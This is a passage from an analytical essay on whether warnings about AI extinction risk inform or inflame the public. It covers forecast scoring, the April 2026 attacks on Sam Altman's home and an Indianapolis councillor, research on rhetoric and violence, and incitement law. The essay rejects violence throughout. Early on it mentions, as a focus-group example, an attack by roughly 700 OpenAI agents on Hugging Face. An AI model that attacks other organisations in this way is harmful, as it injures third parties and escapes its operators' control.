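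For the August groups, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. The company reports that participants no longer dismissed catastrophic risks as fearmongering, but it gives no figures and had no control group. Engagious also changed the August script to acknowledge that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and dropped an unsuccessful claim that AI makes people dumber, so the account of the attack may not be the only reason participants responded differently.

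If the incident did persuade people, they may have been responding to evidence rather than famous names, though they could still have overestimated what it showed about extinction. Engagious also found that participants in July supported its proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaigner may not need to persuade people that AI could kill everyone.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* recommends a strategy of this kind, in which campaigners talk about jobs and children, then use the resulting public pressure to win safety tests and independent audits that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. The paper says news stories about teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots attract attention partly through the availability heuristic, which can make such deaths seem more common than they are. It still considers stories of present harm useful "regardless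 of how common they may be". A campaign could therefore succeed by the paper's standard while making people's estimates of a risk less accurate.

### Why accuracy is hard to score

These experiments and surveys measured people's concern, their estimates of the risk or their support for policies. None of them can show whether a warning brought people's estimates closer to the real risk.

Weather forecasters can check their probabilities, commonly with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A single score is little help in judging a forecaster, but over hundreds of days, one who says "30 percent" when it rains 30 percent of the time will do better than one who always says "90 percent".

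If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts, so scores can be calculated only if extinction has not happened and o is 0. In that case, a forecast of 1 percent scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 10 percent scores 0.01. The lower estimate always gets the better (lower) score, even if the evidence at the time better supported the higher one.

Researchers could instead compare people's estimates with those of experts, but the experts disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) mentions the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. These are extreme cases, but answers also varied widely in a survey of 1,321 AI researchers. Half answered 5 percent or less, and the average was 16.2 percent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential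 risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculated that the middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 percent.

At the Harvard event, the audience's average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. This moved the average closer to the real risk if that risk is above 53.7 percent, the midpoint of the two figures, and further from it if the risk is lower. Most of the AI researchers would say that the average moved further away, though they answered a question that did not assume unimpeded development. Yampolskiy would say that it moved closer, and we can't tell from the survey data who is right.

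Even the median researcher's 5 percent is a doubtful standard. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reported the survey, warned that its participants are experts on AI, not on forecasting, and that few of them can be close to the truth when their answers differ so much. Answers also depend on how a question is worded. In a related study, college graduates gave answers nearly a million times lower when the question format included examples of other improbable events. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the survey of AI researchers, objecting that many of its questions were written from the viewpoint of people who fear extinction.

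In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 people, including specialists and "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting events. The two groups' estimates of extinction risk from AI differed roughly tenfold. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, so their accuracy on those questions gives little reason to prefer either group's view of extinction risk.

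Agreement among AI models wouldn't guarantee accuracy either. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models, and 90 percent of them gave estimates between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, with a median of 10. He thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published surveys. Someone who asked several chatbots might conclude that experts agree about the risk when they don't.

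### Ways to measure understanding

Researchers can measure whether a warning has informed people without knowing the probability of extinction. The simplest way is to ask people factual questions. In March 2026, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) examined factual knowledge of AI and automation in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, although they studied AI's effect on jobs and politics, not existential risk.

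Hou and colleagues also tested comprehension, but only to exclude careless readers. Participants had to answer at least seven of nine questions correctly to pass. Of the 100 people who read the Doomsday articles, 97 passed, compared with 718 of the 800 who read the neutral ones. This shows that people can take in the content of an alarming text, but not that alarm improves comprehension, because the two groups answered questions about different articles.

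A good factual test would include false statements that sound alarming. For example, researchers could show readers of a warning ten frightening statements about the attack on Hugging Face, five of them true (such as that about 700 agents took part) and five false (such as that the agents shut down a power station). A reader who accepts only the five true statements has learned something, while one who accepts all ten has only become more willing to believe bad news. Both would get full marks on a test that left out the false statements.

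Researchers could also test whether people understand the arguments on both sides. They might ask participants to explain why one expert puts the risk at 1 percent and another at 50 percent, then have supporters of each view grade the explanations without knowing which warning each participant had read. The Harvard survey could have asked people to state one of Kestin's objections. Someone can explain an argument well without changing her estimate, so a survey that records only estimates won't show what she has learned.

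The most direct way to test whether a warning informs or inflames people is to see whether strong evidence moves them more than weak evidence. An informal poll by the research group AI Impacts, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, came close to such a test. Americans estimated the risk from AI, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated the risk again. Ten of the arguments were about danger, and the eleventh was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

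On average, the real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points. The music argument, which was irrelevant, was among the least effective at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. The ranking is rough because there were only about 45 people for each argument. Still, it gives little reassurance that people can tell a relevant argument from an irrelevant one.

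The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. One reader of the poll suggested a better explanation than distrust of experts. The argument gave 5 percent as an example of what experts believe, but the median participant had already said 11 percent. People who lowered their estimates may have understood the argument, but a researcher who judged it only by how much concern it caused would count their response as a failure.

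Researchers could also test tone by writing one strong and one weak argument and presenting each in a calm tone to some people and in an alarming tone to others. Here are some invented results for the average rise in concern on a scale of 0 to 100.

| | Strong argument | Weak argument | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm version | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Alarming version | 14 | 13 | 1 |

In this case, the alarming tone increases concern but makes people worse at distinguishing good evidence from bad. If the weak argument had raised concern by only 3 points in both versions, the alarming tone would have made people respond more to good evidence without making them more gullible. People on both sides of the dispute would have to agree beforehand on which argument was stronger, but not on the risk of extinction.

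Warnings also affect what people expect of AI in the near future, and researchers can check those expectations within a year or two. In the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, specialists gave chances of 21 to 44 percent to the results that AI models later achieved on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, while superforecasters gave 7 to 20 percent. A warning that led people to expect faster progress would probably have made their forecasts of these results more accurate, though their forecasts about extinction could still have been wrong.

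## Whether alarming talk about AI leads to violence

The experiments on AI warnings did not test whether warnings make people more willing to hurt someone. In 2026, the accusation that alarming talk leads to violence centred on two attacks four days apart in April. Someone who blames such talk for the attacks may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that it caused these two attacks, that it makes violence more likely in general, or that the people who talk this way are at fault.

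### The attacks of April 2026

*Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Villalobos (2026), gives the government's account of the attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco. The fire burned the top of a driveway gate and hurt nobody. At about 5 a.m. Moreno-Gama reached OpenAI's headquarters and hit the glass doors with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter.

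He was also carrying a document in three parts. In the first, he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed names and addresses of apparent AI executives, board members and investors. He explained that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example" and show that he was "fully sincere". The second part was about AI's risk to humanity, and its title mentioned "our impending extinction".

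Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to state charges, including attempted murder, that carry 19 years to life, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). He also faces federal charges over the fire bomb. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that in July a judge scheduled his preliminary hearing for 19 August. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he was in acute psychosis during the incident, though no court had decided what he did or why when she spoke.

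The other attack was on the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis who had just backed a $500 million data centre in his district. Somebody fired into the house while he and his eight-year-old son were inside, and left a note that read "No data centers". Neither Gibson nor his son was hurt. Fox News' *Indianapolis official's home attacked after vote in favor of controversial data center* (2026) puts the shooting at about 12:45 a.m. on Monday 6 April and reports roughly 13 shots, but Gibson counted at least 15, according to WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home*. Police called the shooting "isolated" and "targeted" but shared nothing about a suspect or motive, according to Wu's *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician who found ‘No data centers’*.

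### Did talk of extinction cause them?

Moreno-Gama's document is the best evidence that alarming talk about AI contributed to the attack on Altman's home. He had also told the makers of the podcast *The Last Invention* that AI would probably end the human race. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Jordyn Abrams, 2026) concludes that this mindset led him to attack.

But the interview took place before the attack, so he had held the belief for some time without acting on it violently. Ward says he had been publicly advocating peaceful measures against the dangers of AI. If so, the belief alone doesn't explain the attack. Ward and his parents say his mental health had changed. Ward has an interest in that explanation because she is defending him, and the FBI describes the attack as planned, though a person can be both ill and capable of planning. Prosecutors also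 left the motive open, saying in the Justice Department's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that they would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he had acted to change public policy or coerce officials.

Talk of extinction could have influenced whom Moreno-Gama attacked even if it didn't make him violent. People with psychosis often build their delusions out of ideas they have come across. Someone who had never heard that AI might kill everyone would have had little reason to go to Altman's house, but might have attacked someone else. A trial could establish what Moreno-Gama read and believed, but is much less likely to establish what he would have done if he had read something else.

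Altman suggested in a post that a critical profile of him in *The New Yorker* earlier that week might also have played a role, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026). The article is unlikely to have prompted the trip, though. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Moreno-Gama had checked into a San Francisco hotel by 6 April, the Monday of that week. But Altman also wrote in the same post that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

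Nothing connects the Indianapolis shooting with warnings of extinction. Residents of Martindale-Brightwood, the neighbourhood where the data centre was planned, had protested against it for months. Earlier industry, including a lead facility, had polluted the area, and local organisers feared that the data centre would set it back. An attacker who shared their concerns could have opposed the building even while thinking AI perfectly safe.

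### Does such talk make violence more likely?

Even if talk of extinction caused neither attack, it could raise the risk of others. Abrams argues that people who expect the end of the world tolerate more risk, and so are more willing to support or commit extreme acts to prevent it. She cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans said they were living in the end times, and notes that the Islamic State used an apocalyptic vision to justify its brutality. She wants AI executives to be open about risks but avoid "doomerism".

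Forty percent of American adults is about 100 million people, and almost none of them have attacked anyone to prevent an apocalypse. The comparison with the Islamic State is also weak, because its leaders ordered their followers to kill. Abrams's advice would make it hard for executives to be open about the risks, since her examples of apocalyptic language include Altman's remark to a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

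Still, a weak influence could matter if enough people are exposed to it. Suppose 100 million people hear warnings that AI may cause extinction, and that without the warnings each would have a one in 100 million chance of attacking an AI company in a given year. We should then expect one attack a year without the warnings, and three if the warnings triple each person's chance. The two extra attacks could kill people, but researchers couldn't detect the change by experiment, because among 10,000 participants the expected number of attacks a year would rise only from 0.0001 to 0.0003.

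Researchers therefore ask people whether they approve of violence. The best-known experiments on rhetoric are in Nathan Kalmoe's "Fueling the Fire" (2014). Before the 2010 congressional elections, he showed people one of two versions of political advertisements. Both made the same points, but one used mild combat metaphors, such as promising to "fight" for voters instead of work for them. He then asked whether violence against political leaders was ever acceptable. In all three experiments, two of which used national samples, the metaphors increased support for violence among people with aggressive personalities, especially young adults.

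Kalmoe's findings apply only partly to AI. He varied the metaphors but not the size of the danger, and a warning of extinction needn't use the language of combat. The one-sentence statement of 2023 doesn't, though PauseAI's line that the contest is "humanity vs AI" is much closer to what he tested. His participants also only answered questions, and most people who say in a survey that violence is sometimes justified will never commit any. Sean Westwood and colleagues argued in 2022 that such surveys exaggerate support for violence because some respondents answer carelessly and many questions are vague. Still, Kalmoe's results suggest that speakers should consider their most aggressive listeners as well as their average ones.

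Abrams makes a related argument in *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online*, a November 2026 analysis for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology. She argues that social media posts hostile to technology may lead to violence or help existing extremist movements exploit people's complaints about AI. Some extremists want only to destroy technology, or one kind of it, while some anarchists and eco-fascists see technology as one of several enemies.

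She supports this with selected cases, which can't show how many people saw similar posts and did nothing. Her history of the movement also makes AI warnings look less important as a cause of violence. The movement's leading figure is Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people between 1978 and 1995. Long before any technology executive warned about superintelligence, he believed that the industrial system was beyond human control.

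Abrams also quotes a study that found a "robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. Fear of technology may cause some of that support, but people who feel powerless or distrust the government may be more inclined both to fear technology and to approve of violence. The association is consistent with both explanations.

Americans' support for political violence decreased in mid-2026, according to a preprint listed in *Political Violence*, the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's summary of surveys that began in 2022. Support for violence has therefore not simply risen along with alarm about AI. This is mildly reassuring about the public as a whole, but it is weak evidence about the few people who might carry out an attack, because their number could grow while general support fell.

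### Data centres, distrust and inevitability

Two weeks before her essay on apocalyptic rhetoric, Abrams put more emphasis on politics in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (2026). She attributes the rise of violence against technology to opposition to data centres, technology companies' closeness to government, and fear of AI's effects on society. She cites surveys in which 17 percent of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time, and 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

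The political-violence scholar Yannick Veilleux-Lepage groups the grievances that AI creates into three kinds: changes to the economy, changes in the power of the state and other institutions, and damage to social and personal life. He thinks these grievances are more dangerous because it is often unclear who is responsible when AI harms people, and because the technology changes faster than governments can regulate it or compensate those it hurts. Someone who loses her job to software, for example, may not know whether to blame her employer, the developer or the government, and a law that might have helped her may come years too late.

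This account fits the Indianapolis shooting better than the theory about apocalyptic talk does, but it is still a guess because no suspect or motive is known. It also shares that theory's weakness, since millions of people distrust the government and worry about their jobs, and very few of them shoot at anyone.

The two explanations imply different responses. If apocalyptic talk is the main cause, speakers should tone it down. If people turn to violence because nobody in power responds to them, quieter warnings could make matters worse by giving legislators less reason to act. In the earlier essay, Abrams proposes that governments take public concerns seriously and watch for signs of violent intent instead of treating local opposition as a security threat. Fourteen states were considering a pause on new data centres while they studied the effects, and she thought such measures might relieve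 some of the pressure.

Telling people that AI is inevitable may be more dangerous than telling them that it is deadly. A person who believes that AI could kill everyone, but that a treaty could prevent it, has a reason to campaign for the treaty. If she also believes that competition makes any slowdown impossible, voting and petitions will seem pointless to her. Most people in that position would probably give up, but a few might consider violence. Companies spread this message when they say that if they don't build superintelligence, somebody else will. Abrams makes a similar claim in her essay against apocalyptic rhetoric, where she writes that "caution is not possible given the marketplace competition". No experiment has tested whether this belief makes people more willing to use violence, so the argument is no better supported than Abrams's argument about talk of extinction.

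### "Why only words?"

Critics sometimes argue that if people who warn of extinction really believed a few companies were about to kill everyone, they would do more than write books and hold meetings. They conclude that these people either don't mean what they say or ought to approve of violence. Moreno-Gama's document contains the same inference, because he seems to have thought that attacking Altman would prove his sincerity.

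One answer is that violence wouldn't reduce the danger. If somebody killed the head of an AI company, the board would appoint a successor and the company's competitors would carry on. Yudkowsky and Soares say that violence would make the international agreement they want harder to reach. It would also give governments a reason to treat peaceful critics as a threat. Abrams reports that law enforcement agencies have already begun monitoring local opposition to data centres.

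Someone who simply multiplies probabilities by lives might conclude that preventing extinction justifies murder. With eight billion people alive, an act that has a one in a million chance of preventing extinction saves 8,000 lives on average. But if the same act has a two in a million chance of wrecking an agreement that would have prevented extinction, it also causes 16,000 deaths on average, for a net loss of 8,000 lives. Nobody can estimate either probability to within one in a million. Very high stakes therefore don't favour violence unless the person knows whether it would help or harm, and there are good reasons to think it would harm.

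A person who relied only on this answer would have to reconsider whenever circumstances changed. The other answer is that murder is wrong even when it might do some good. Most people accept this in other cases. For example, a surgeon may not kill one patient to give his organs to five others, even if she sincerely wants to save them.

Yudkowsky can oppose private attacks and still support airstrikes on rogue data centres, though the combination makes his position look less consistent. He is calling for states to enforce a public agreement, and anyone could avoid an airstrike by obeying the rules, whereas a private attacker chooses his own victims and answers to nobody. People who support an armed police force can likewise oppose vigilantes. Someone can accept the distinction between state enforcement and private violence and still think the airstrikes reckless.

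Campaign groups have also rejected violence in practice. PauseAI requires its protests to be peaceful. In November 2025 Stop AI, a group that has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, expelled one of its founders, saying he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence. The group said it had also warned the police that he might be a danger to AI developers. OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors that week. A suspicious reader may discount a statement condemning violence because it is easy to make, but reporting a founder to the police is much better evidence that the group is sincere.

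But the episode also shows that a group can preach nonviolence and still include someone who abandons it. Critics can fairly ask whether campaigns about extinction attract such people. Many other causes attract them too, and critics would have to compare the groups' members to show that these campaigns attract more.

### What American law counts as incitement

The leading case on advocacy of violence is *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Ohio had convicted Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, of advocating violence as a means of political reform after he told a filmed rally that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government continued to suppress white people. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, holding that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker means to produce "imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed.

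The Supreme Court has read "imminent" narrowly. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), it overturned the conviction of a protester who shouted, as police cleared an anti-war demonstration from a street, that the crowd would take the street back later. The Court reasoned that at worst he was advocating illegal action at some indefinite time. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), it protected a speech in which a civil rights leader told a crowd that anyone who broke a boycott would have his neck broken. The Court noted that no violence had followed soon afterwards.

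A sentence such as "AI could kill everyone within ten years, and Congress should stop it" meets none of the conditions for incitement. The speaker asks for a law rather than a crime, nobody is likely to riot on hearing it, and a listener who commits a crime months later has had time to think. The warning is protected however much it frightens the audience, and whether it is accurate or exaggerated.

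Speech can also be illegal if it amounts to a threat, even an implicit one. In 2002 a federal appeals court held that an anti-abortion group had threatened doctors by publishing their names on posters in the style of "wanted" notices. The posters didn't openly threaten anyone, but three doctors named on similar posters had been murdered, so the doctors had good reason to be afraid. Publishing a list of AI executives' home addresses could raise the question of whether the list was a threat.

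The law therefore allows people to say a good deal that they shouldn't, and a speaker who has broken no law may still deserve some blame. Judges set the limit where they did partly because officials are tempted to call their critics dangerous.

### What a careful speaker can change

To see when a speaker is at fault, suppose an owner reads an accurate notice about the faulty gas heater and throws a brick through the director's window. The notice contributed to the attack, because without it the owner wouldn't have known about the valve. But the other owners needed the information, and the company could not have provided it in a form that nobody would misuse. We would judge the notice differently if it had printed the director's address or accused him, without evidence, of letting children die to save money, because neither addition would help anyone fix a heater.

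The same distinction applies to AI. As Soares argued, a person who believes extinction is a serious risk misleads people if she leaves it out. She doesn't have to call developers murderers or say humanity is at war. Kalmoe's experiments give some support for dropping such language, and little would be lost, because it contains no information about the danger. She may still need to name a company and say what it did wrong. This may make people angry for good reason, and even justified anger can do harm, but she can direct it at a decision the company could reverse.

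A speaker who warns about AI can also tell people what they can lawfully do. Telling them to write to their representative is a weak response to a warning that the world may end. Pointing to a particular bill, hearing or treaty proposal is better, because listeners can see who would have to do what. Offering lawful options is hardest for speakers who expect catastrophe very soon. Abrams points out that democracy is slow, and that people who think time is short may take matters into their own hands. A speaker who expects superintelligence in three years shouldn't pretend to expect it in thirty, but she can describe what a legislature could do this year.

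Stating uncertainty also helps, because a listener who knows that experts disagree about the danger has more reason to doubt that he alone understands what must be done. Speakers should be just as open about how little anyone knows about what would make AI safer, since a would-be attacker also has to be sure that an attack would help.

Finally, she can condemn violence before anybody commits it. Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason reported some evidence in *Radical American Partisanship* (2022) that people support violence less when leaders they trust reject it. Nobody has tested this with warnings about AI. If it holds there, the people best placed to dissuade someone like the man who wrote "Your Last Warning" are those who share his fear of extinction, because he already distrusts the companies.
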